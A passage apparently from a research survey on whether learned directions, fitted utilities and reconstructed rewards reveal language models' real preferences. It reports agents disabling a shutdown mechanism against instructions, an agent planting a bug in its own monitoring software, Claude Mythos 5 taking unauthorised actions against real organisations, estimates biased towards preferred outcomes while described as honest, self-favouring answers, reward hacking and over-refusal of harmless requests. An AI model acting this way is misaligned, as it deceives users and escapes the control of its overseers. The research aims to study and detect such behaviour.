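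Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that the test in the table's second row would reject even the third neuron, which everyone agrees is the right answer. The output depends on activations only along (0, 2, 1), and the third neuron's direction has a component of (0, 0.4, 0.2) along that line. Swapping along that component moves the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the way to 5.

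This figure assumes that the shortened vector isn't rescaled. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the loss completely in this example, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger. The new state is (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5. A version of their objection still holds, because the test can't identify the misleading direction with or without rescaling. The misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling, more than the third neuron does, and both keep their full effect with it.

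Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP result needs explaining. The swap made GPT-2 give the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a null result. A measure based on the right name's lead over the wrong one can make a trivial change look large. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components often contribute to one answer, so three that each removed half the lead could together change it.

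The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want a learned direction to work on examples it wasn't trained on. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also found a good direction in the residual stream and almost nothing in the MLP. The residual stream direction gave the predicted answer about 70% of the time. Both groups reject the idea that a direction matters just because activations differ along it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and then identifying which components write to the direction and which read from it.

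### How training inflates an effect

The residual-stream direction in the table has a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the method. They compared the effects of learned directions with the effect of copying the whole state from one run to another at the same place. This copying involves no training, so no training objective can inflate its effect.

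For small changes, the mathematics is short. Let Δ be the difference between the two states, and let w be the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest. Then

effect of swapping the whole state = w·Δ

effect of swapping along a direction d of length 1 = (w·d)(d·Δ)

If researchers split the state into perpendicular directions, the effects of those directions add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others opposes it.

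Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does swapping only along (1, 0), the direction in which the input changes the state. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and swapping along the remaining direction has an effect of −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect because it also moves the state along the second coordinate, which the input never changes, not because it isolates the variable better.

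If w is (0, 1) instead, swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. Like the misleading swap in the three-neuron network, this swap combines a coordinate that varies but doesn't affect the output with one that could affect the output but doesn't vary.

A training objective that rewards larger effects will tend to find the halfway direction. If θ is the angle between the average change in the state and the direction the output reads, the largest possible effect is

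largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle just before the output in tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7 degrees, at which one direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

The researchers tested the theory on 90 tasks and fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. Distributed alignment search with its usual objective exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. When the researchers changed the objective to aim for the whole-state effect instead of the largest one, searches from the same starting points typically came within about 3% of the target.

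The excess also persisted in tests on new examples. Such tests can detect a direction that works only for the names or cities in the training data, but not a push that works equally well on every example.

In six smaller models, learned directions had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places, they changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, but some were larger. For example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B read a film review containing the word "cherished", copying the whole state at that word in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while the learned direction had 86%. When the researchers froze the model's attention, which controls how much each word draws on earlier ones, the learned direction's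 effect fell to 9%. The direction had worked mainly by making later layers attend more to that word.

This affects published comparisons of methods. The benchmark CausalGym ranks methods by the size of their effects, and distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the lead to its objective, so it is poor evidence that the method finds variables more precisely. They recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

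1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place.
2. Report the ratio of the two effects, and don't treat any excess as stronger evidence.
3. If copying the whole state has no effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

They also recommend freezing attention to see how much of the effect depends on it.

The comparison measures only the size of an effect. In the three-neuron network, the misleading swap has the same effect as copying the whole state, so it would pass the comparison. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 would show an excess, although Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that the model uses it. An excess is therefore a reason to discount the measured effect, but it doesn't show that the direction is wrong.

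Gilg and colleagues found Gemma's preference vector by fitting it to utilities, not by optimizing it to change choices. This is fairly reassuring, because Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions chosen without regard to their effect, such as the difference between two average activations, had effects close to the effect of swapping the whole state. But their models had no chat training, unlike Gemma's Assistant, and their experiments swapped naturally occurring activations, whereas steering adds a vector at whatever strength the researcher chooses. A swing from 1% to 99% shows how far steering can push Gemma, and it may be much larger than the direction's usual contribution.

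### Steering that works on average

Steering may shift the average as intended but fail on many individual examples. Suppose steering along a direction raises the chance of choosing debugging by 30 percentage points in 80% of cases and lowers it by 20 points in the rest. The average gain is 20 points, but if the direction represented how much the model favours debugging, steering along it shouldn't lower the chance in a fifth of cases.

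*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studied why some behaviours are harder to steer than others, using 36 sets of two-choice questions and Llama 2-7B-Chat. A steering vector is usually the average difference between activations on examples with and without a behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and also when the two groups of examples were well separated along the vector. When the differences disagree, a single direction is probably a poor approximation to whatever the model represents, and changing the steering strength will not fix that.

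Researchers can check both conditions before steering. For a preference vector, they could compare pairs of similar tasks, one the model likes and one it doesn't, and see whether the differences are consistent across topics.

Differently worded training prompts gave clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, yet the vectors worked about equally well. The success of one vector is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that exact direction.

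Steering also transfers poorly. A vector may lose its effect when the prompt changes, and one taken from examples of a writing style can become weaker when the model writes a summary or an email. A direction that controls choices between tasks may do little when the model is working on one. Researchers should report the spread of effects across examples, including how many are the opposite of what was intended, and test the vector in the setting they want to make claims about.

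### What each result supports

The table shows what each kind of result would justify saying about a preference direction.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts preferences better than control tasks and the text alone | The activations contain information about preferences | Whether the model uses it |
| Adding the direction changes choices, and random directions don't | The direction can control choices in that setting | Whether it does so in ordinary runs |
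| Removing it changes choices, and the model still understands the tasks | Choices depend on something along the direction | Whether that is a preference or something related, such as topic |
| Removing it changes nothing | The model can choose without it | Whether it is one of several copies |
| Swapping in its natural values changes choices, by no more than swapping the whole state | The effect is no larger than one the network produces there | Whether the swap used the normal pathway |
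| The effect holds across examples and topics | The direction is a reliable control for choices of that kind | Whether it affects other behaviour |

Researchers have found the first, second and fourth results for Gemma's direction, but nobody has measured how much that direction contributes to an ordinary choice. They have found only the first result for Qwen's direction.

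## Whether fitted values predict conduct outside the choice test

A fitted utility function, like Gemma's preference direction, may account for a model's choices but not predict anything else it does. Several groups tested this in 2026 by measuring models' preferences in one setting and looking for effects in another, and their results seem to conflict.

### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman ran the most direct test. They fitted a Thurstonian utility model to the choices of seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, country or animal species. The utilities predicted nearly all held-out choices, and within a group they almost always rose with the number of lives saved.

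The researchers then offered the outcomes as prizes. Each model wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, all as entries in a competition. The researchers told the model that a sponsor would pay for a stated outcome if its entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in whether this outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the two entries in both orders without seeing the prizes, and could declare a tie.

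If the utilities motivated the models, entries written for the better prize should have won more often. The first row of the table shows that they won barely more often. The other rows give the results when the researchers changed something else about the prompt.

| Entry | Compared with | Share of wins, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility prize | Low-utility prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
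| Told to make the greatest possible effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told "you are a world-class" writer or translator | Told "you are a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Both sides of the effort test had the same prize, a health project at a children's hospital. The effort instruction produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the high-utility prize produced no clear improvement. So the models could write better entries, and the judges could notice the difference. At the top of the interval for the prizes, the lead over 50% would be about 13% as large as the lead from the effort instruction.

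The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high and low prizes. The entry with the better prize won about 24% of all comparisons and lost about 22%.

Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. The models were apparently not already doing their best, because their entries for high-utility prizes won only 48.6% of comparisons with the ordinary entries from the effort test, and entries written under the effort instruction had easily beaten those same ordinary entries. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with checkable answers, the success rates were 57.7% for a high-utility prize, 59.5% for a low-utility one and 57.3% for none.

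The check on the size of the prizes is less conclusive. Each extra unit of difference in utility multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. If the true multiplier were 1.14, a 50% chance of winning at the smallest difference (0.31) would rise to about 63% at the largest (4.23). The tenth of comparisons with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the win rate did not rise steadily across the other nine tenths.

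The harmful prizes complicate the result because they show that an outcome can affect the quality of a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman chose these prizes without using any model's ranking, and training had probably taught models to avoid them. But many of the low-utility prizes in the main test were good things, such as saving one jellyfish. Since the zero point of a fitted utility is arbitrary, a low score doesn't mean the model objects to the outcome. Models may do worse work for outcomes they object to without doing better work for outcomes they like. Researchers could test this by adding harmful outcomes and "no change" to the fitted ranking, then checking whether quality falls as utility drops below "no change".

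Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that a preference affects behaviour in other contexts, and that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. They did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost, and they acknowledge that preferences might influence behaviour in situations they didn't study.

### Answers that favour a preferred outcome

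In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) examined whether models' preferences affect the content of their answers, rather than the quality, and found this effect in every frontier model they tested. They wrote sets of prompts that make the same request but differ in which answer the model might have a reason to favour.

In one task, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of something obscure, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second prompt swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's median answer when nobody mentions a bet, so a model that ignored the bet would cause the good donation about half the time. If p is the share of answers that cause it, averaged over both prompts, then

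bias = 2(p − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so about 90% of their estimates caused the good donation. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the frontier models, at 0.16, so 58% of its estimates did.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had to estimate fewer than 40 million spots to cause the good donation. It first estimated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often admitted in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good donation. A surrogate fitted to a model's own account of its aims would therefore have worked better for Qwen than for Claude.

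It isn't clear how much of this bias comes from moral values. The bias was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked. If a small embarrassment biases an estimate as much as a charitable donation does, the size of the bias is a poor guide to how much the model values the outcome.

Claude models also favoured Anthropic, the company that develops them. When users asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years, Claude gave lower probabilities to those considering an investment in Anthropic than to those considering another company. In another test, a user was choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one, and asked for relevant research. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their work in 50% of its answers when the duller job was at Anthropic, compared with 15% when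 the user would be leaving Anthropic.

The bias also appeared when the coding agent Claude Code graded mathematical proofs. One model had written all the answers, but each carried a random label naming one of four models. Claude Code chose the answer labelled "Claude Opus 3" 37% of the time and the one labelled "GPT-4o" 26% of the time, compared with 25% for each if it were unbiased. OpenAI's agent, Codex, treated those two labels equally on the proofs but favoured "GPT-4o" on a set of everyday questions. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI in the investment and job questions, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

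These results all show that something other than accuracy influenced the answers. They are weaker evidence that *measured* values predict conduct, because Betley and colleagues inferred the values from the same answers they are supposed to explain. GPT-5.6 may be good at ignoring the bet or may care little about the donation. The researchers also developed most of the tasks by testing Claude models first, so the results can't fairly rank the companies.

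### Preferences measured separately

Two of their experiments measured preferences separately. In one, models rated 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends gave the model two of the activities and asked it to pick one at random. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82.

Giving GPT-5.5 a source of randomness reduced its bias, but the size of the reduction depended on the source. With a tool that returned the exact time, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often checked the time before deciding which digits would select which activity. With a coin-flip tool, where heads naturally means the first option, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at maximum reasoning.

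The ratings may partly reflect concern for the friends. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 how good each activity would be for the user, those scores predicted its picks almost as well, with a correlation of 0.80. Each set of scores still predicted the picks after the researchers controlled for the other, with correlations of 0.49 for the model's own preferences and 0.40 for the user's welfare.

The other experiment comes closest to contradicting Zhou and Ackerman. Betley and colleagues asked models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a payment tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Models tried more often for recipients they had rated higher. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers call this experiment exploratory. It had fewer than 20 recipients,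 so a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the result for Opus is reasonably secure.

Betley and colleagues also checked whether current models deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities because of their values. They found no such effect.

### Questionnaires and games

Preferences from one set of choices may also fail to predict another set of choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared 15 questionnaire-style tests with three games. Most of the tests came from research on people, and they asked models to divide money or to trade it against environmental benefits. In the games, the model and a scripted partner made decisions that affected each other's earnings and the environment:

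- In the public goods game, a contribution raises the pair's total earnings but costs the contributor money.
- In the collective-risk game, the players may lose money if they contribute too little between them.
- In the resource game, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

The researchers fitted the same utility function to both kinds of choice:

U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a·Y] − θ_eq·|X − Y| + θ_env·E

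Here X is the model's own money, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental outcome. The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env set the importance of money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The altruism weight θ_a is the share of concern about money that goes to the partner, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The researchers divided U by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes.

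Without any instructions about what to value, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B all had an altruism weight of about one half in the questionnaires, meaning they gave the partner's money the same weight as their own. In every game, the altruism weight was close to zero. The environment also mattered much less in the games.

This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose each token contributed in the public goods game returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.6 to the partner. Leaving equality and the environment aside, the value of contributing one more token is proportional to

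(1 − θ_a)(0.6 − 1) + θ_a × 0.6

This is +0.1 when θ_a = 0.5, so the model should contribute everything, and −0.4 when θ_a = 0, so it should contribute nothing.

Poor planning can't be the whole explanation for the mismatch. Abels and colleagues used the questionnaire weights to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there was no later round to plan for. In every combination of model and game, the model earned more for itself than the weights predicted.

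Weights from one game were more useful for predicting choices in another. In this part of the study, the researchers gave the models personas with instructions about what to value, and fitted both the weights and several decision-making habits, such as repeating the previous move. They used the fit from one game to predict choices in the others. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as ones that assumed the models followed their personas' instructions perfectly.

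Transfer between games was still limited. When the instructions told the models to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk game but 0.423 in the resource game. The researchers used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so they can't tell how much the wording contributed. The word "game" or the presence of a partner might prompt a model to play to win, in which case its self-interest would come from taking the role of a player.

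### What might reconcile the results

A model's preferences may mainly affect what it chooses, and there is little evidence that they affect how well it writes or solves problems. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of research by Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In the other experiments too, preferences mainly affected choices, such as which number to pick, which paper to cite or whether to retry a payment.

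One possible reason is that picking often settles the outcome directly. The expected benefit of an action is

(increase in the chance of the outcome) × (difference in utility)

An estimate on the right side of the threshold guarantees the good donation, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning. If extra effort raised that chance from 20% to 25%, the expected benefit would be a twentieth as large as if it decided the outcome. But if a model saw no drawback to effort, even a small benefit should be enough to make it do its best for a prize it liked, and an instruction to try harder would not help. The instruction helped a great deal, so this explanation works only if the models treat effort as a drawback.

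Models might also doubt that the sponsor exists. Doubt is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because models can't verify a user's bet with a friend either, and the bet still changed their estimates. The harmful prizes also changed the models' writing under the same kind of prompt, but this doesn't prove that the models believed the offer. A harmful phrase could trigger caution even in a scenario a model considers fictional.

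A language model may not adjust its effort according to its preferences, whereas people can decide to work harder for a cause they care about. The model may write better when asked to because training taught it to follow instructions, without having a similar link between the outcomes it prefers and the quality of its work. Retrying a failed payment is different because the model has to choose after each failure whether to continue. This explanation is the most plausible of the three, since it also accounts for the split between advice and performance that Slama and colleagues found, but nobody has tested it directly.

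The choice of models might also matter. Zhou and Ackerman mostly tested cheaper models with reasoning turned off, while Betley and colleagues focused on frontier models that reason before they answer.

The gap between questionnaires and games needs a separate explanation, because the model chooses between options in both. The gap looks more like an effect of format and role, which can change a model's preferences before it acts on them.

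### An experiment to decide between them

A decisive experiment would use the same models, outcomes and fitted utilities throughout, and change one feature of the situation at a time:

1. Fit each model's utilities to outcomes that the researchers can really bring about, such as small donations to different charities.
2. Attach high- and low-utility outcomes to three kinds of conduct: giving an estimate, retrying a failed action and writing an essay.
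3. Vary whether the model's output settles the outcome. For essays, the donation could depend on reaching a fixed score in one condition and on beating unknown rivals in another.
4. Vary how credible the offer is, for instance by letting the model check records of earlier donations. Ask separate copies of the model how likely they think the payment is.
5. Include prompts with no outcome and prompts with a plain effort instruction, to confirm that the conduct can change.

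The explanations predict different results.

| Where the preferred outcome makes a difference | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In all three kinds of conduct, once the output settles the outcome | The link between effort and prize was too weak in the writing competition |
| In all three, but only when the offer is credible | The models doubted the sponsor |
| In estimates and retries but never in essays | Preferences affect what the model picks but not how well it writes |
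| In none of them | The utilities describe only the choice test, and something else caused the biased estimates |

For the essays, detecting a true win rate of 52% with 80% probability would take about 4,900 comparisons that have a winner. If the judges again declared ties in more than half of cases, the researchers would need over 10,000 comparisons in total.

With an open-weight model such as Gemma, researchers could also strengthen or weaken the preference direction while the model reads about the prize. If this changed the model's choices but not its essays, the direction would be an internal variable for choosing, with no evidence that it is a broader motive.

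### Looking for a motive after misconduct

The same approach can help when a model has already done something wrong and researchers want to know why. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, gives the example of a company that catches its coding agent putting a bug in the software that monitors the agent. The agent may be scheming against its developers, or it may have been confused or made a mistake. Each explanation calls for a different response. A follow-up paper, *Model Incrimination*, provides six simulated environments in which models behave in worrying ways, so that researchers can practise investigating the causes. Researchers begin an investigation by listing possible explanations.

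A possible motive can be tested if it predicts how behaviour should change under a different prompt. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while working on maths problems, despite instructions not to. Self-preservation could explain this, but so could the models' instructions to finish the problems. The behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. A strong desire to keep running should have survived that clarification, but the test can't rule out a weaker desire that gives way to a clear order.

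Anthropic has automated part of this work. Its system writes an explanation of a behaviour, then tests whether specific edits to the prompt change that behaviour. The researchers rely on the measured effects of the edits and don't treat the explanations as ground truth, because a language model writes them and they may be incomplete or partly wrong.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a more serious case. In July 2026, the institute found that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In a technical paper quoted by Willison, the institute counted 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Only some of these targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 targeted an open-source software project. To the institute's knowledge,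 nobody was harmed. The paper does not settle how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

Checking whether the model still attacks once it is convinced the target is real would help show its motive. If it attacked only because it thought the target was part of a simulation, attacks should become less common. If it was willing to harm people to complete the task, the attacks might continue. In October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model pursued the attack.

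Telling a model that a target is real may not be enough for a fair test, because the model may not believe it. In separate incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. To separate these causes, researchers would need to record what they told the model about the target and also measure what it believes.

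## Whether surrogates recover objectives that were put there on purpose

Nobody knows for certain why Claude Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project, so investigators have no known answer to check their explanations against. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on an objective they chose. They can then test whether a method recovers that objective from the model alone.

Planted objectives are the closest thing the field has to known answers for checking a surrogate. But a planted objective may be simpler than one that arises in ordinary training, or the network may encode it more cleanly, so a method that recovers planted objectives might not recover natural ones. The supposedly known answer can also be wrong, because a model may not learn the objective it was trained on.

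### Two objectives that coincide in training

CoinRun is the plainest case of a wrong key. Suppose a researcher fits a surrogate to the agent's behaviour in the training levels, using two features:

score = a·c + b·e

Here c is 1 if the agent reaches the coin, and e is 1 if it reaches the end of the level. The coin is always at the end, so c and e are always equal and only the sum of their weights, a + b, affects the fit. Weights of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all fit perfectly, however many of these levels the researcher adds. A single level with the coin somewhere else can give the three surrogates different predictions.

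Even then, how often an agent gets the coin can be a misleading measure of whether it wants the coin, since an agent can run into one by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained had a policy, which chose its moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right, straight through it, in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. The reward was for getting the coin, so a researcher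 who took the critic as a summary of the agent's objective would have been wrong about both the reward and the behaviour.

The amount of variation needed to separate two objectives depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough to make an agent seek coins everywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for reaching cheese near the top right corner of a maze kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

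Sometimes the reward doesn't determine which objective is correct. The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in training had specified whether colour or shape mattered, and the agent went to the gem 89% of the time.

### Reconstructing a reward from outputs

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied it to two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The method has four steps:

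1. Train the model with a known reward, here the score of a toxicity classifier with its sign reversed.
2. Pair non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the model before that training.
3. Put a linear layer on top of the original network's activations h, so that each output o gets a score R(o) = w·h(o) + b.
4. Adjust w and b so that the non-toxic output in each pair scores higher, with a heavier penalty for pairs in the wrong order.

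The recovered rewards classified 84.15% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, where guessing would get 50%. Both did slightly better than the original reward, which is a reason for caution, because a faithful copy would have made the same mistakes. The test measures how well the surrogate detects toxicity, and the researchers' choice of pairs had already directed it toward toxicity. The model's training still mattered, since accuracy fell to about 50% when they applied the method to a badly trained version of the smaller model.

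Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The larger model is a much weaker test because the original reward had only lowered its probability of toxic output from 23.7% to 22.2%.

The ambiguity of rewards also appeared in practice. The researchers saved 60 versions of the smaller model's surrogate as it trained. Eight classified sentences about equally well but assigned very different scores, some mainly rewarding clean sentences and others mainly penalizing toxic ones. Part of this variety is harmless, because a surrogate that rewards clean sentences and one that penalizes toxic ones may differ only by a constant. Every version came from a model trained on a single reward, which makes it hard to accept Joselowitz and colleagues'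 view that the variety is a strength because it might reflect the range of human preferences.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure the ambiguity by estimating a range of plausible weights instead of one set. They assume that

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = σ(α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))

where o⁺ comes from the trained model and o⁻ from the baseline, φ lists the features of an output, θ holds the weights, α is a constant and σ converts any number into a probability. Each new batch of pairs updates the range. If the range shrinks, they count this as evidence that the ambiguity is falling.

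Their calculation treats the weights as independent, which can hide the ambiguity that CoinRun illustrates. Suppose two features always occur together. Each weight starts with a variance of 1, and the data fix the sum of the weights to within a variance of 0.01. The true variance of each weight is still about 0.5, because the data don't show how to divide the sum between them. The independent approximation gives about 0.01, which would suggest that both weights are known precisely. *Learning from Failures* (2025) addresses the ambiguity by including the cases that go wrong in the fit, which helps rule out rewards that ordinary pairs can't.

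### The reward implied by a model's probabilities

For some models, researchers can read off part of a reward without fitting anything. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from a starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. KL measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the cost of that difference. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the best possible model under this objective is

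π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The first term is the *implicit reward*, which anyone with both models can calculate. The second term depends only on the prompt, and calculating it would require the true reward of every possible answer.

The prompt term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Suppose β is 1, the starting model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and training changes this to 80% and 20%. The implicit rewards are 0.47 and −0.92, a gap of 1.39. True rewards of 1.39 and 0 would produce this gap, but so would 101.39 and 100. The implicit reward therefore ranks answers to one prompt but can't show whether a good limerick earned a higher reward than mediocre debugging. To compare tasks, a researcher has to offer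 both in one prompt, as Gilg and colleagues did.

The implicit reward also leaves out preferences the starting model already had. If a model chose debugging over limericks 90% of the time before training and still does so afterwards, both implicit rewards are zero. This omission could be large. When Murthy and colleagues tracked the weights in their model of polite speech through training, the choice of starting model seemed to affect them more than the feedback data or the training method did. The study had no planted weights to check these against, so the comparison is only suggestive.

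The implicit reward is also too sensitive to the wording of answers. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared it with an explicit reward, which applies a linear layer to the model's activations. They trained both kinds to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. Both were perfect on the original answers. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. Raising the probability of one phrasing can lower the probability of another with the same meaning, whereas the model's activations for the two tend to be similar.

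This favors linear surrogates fitted to activations, at least when only the wording changes. But when the subject moved from general chat to mathematics or code, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit one or better. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that implicit rewards consistently do worse, but that result may depend on which changes it tested.

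Razin and colleagues also showed that a model can rank answers well without being able to produce good ones. They trained a model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never generated a valid route. A model's failure to bring about an outcome is therefore only weak evidence that it gives the outcome a low score.

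### Looking for reward hacking inside a reconstruction

A model *hacks* its reward when it earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, for example by padding an answer because the grader scores long ones higher. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct a reward in *IR³* and then inspect its internals for signs of hacking.

They show a second network one answer from the trained model and four from the model before training, all to the same prompt. The network R learns to pick out the trained model's answer, with probability

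P(answer i) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(x, yⱼ))

Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so this method can't recover the prompt term either.

Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five known rewards. The reconstructed rewards ranked two answers in the same order as the originals in 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards were nearly as good as the original models, winning 45.8% to 49.2% of head-to-head comparisons. These win rates are only limited evidence that a reconstructed reward is correct, because a method that copies the trained model's preferences directly, without reconstructing a separate reward, won 49.6% on average, compared with 48.1% for the reconstruction.

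The more distinctive step is to break the reward into parts. The last layer of R is linear, so any way of writing its input as a sum also splits the reward into a sum. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The result is

R ≈ Σᵢ ωᵢfᵢ + c

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and ωᵢ its effect on the reward. This is a linear surrogate whose features come from the network instead of a researcher's list.

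They then flagged features that made unusually large contributions to the reward on answers already known to be hacked. For a model that had learned to write long answers, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: wordiness, restatement, needless caveats and padding. A score based on the flagged features ranked a hacked answer above a clean one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple rule designed to detect the same fault.

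Interventions on the reward give better evidence that the flagged features matter. In an overcautious model, penalising them reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. But the method first needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking, so it can help explain a known fault but is much less suited to finding an unsuspected one. Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards could explain the same model, and claim only that theirs explains the change in behaviour.

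### Random weights for a hundred characters

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted objectives that were themselves weighted sums. They invented 100 shoppers, such as a Macbeth who chooses between condos and a Thor who chooses between refrigerators. Each shopper had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the product, and always picked the option with the higher total:

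score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ω₅x₅

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without showing the models the shoppers' weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices as each shopper and used logistic regression to estimate the weights from those choices.

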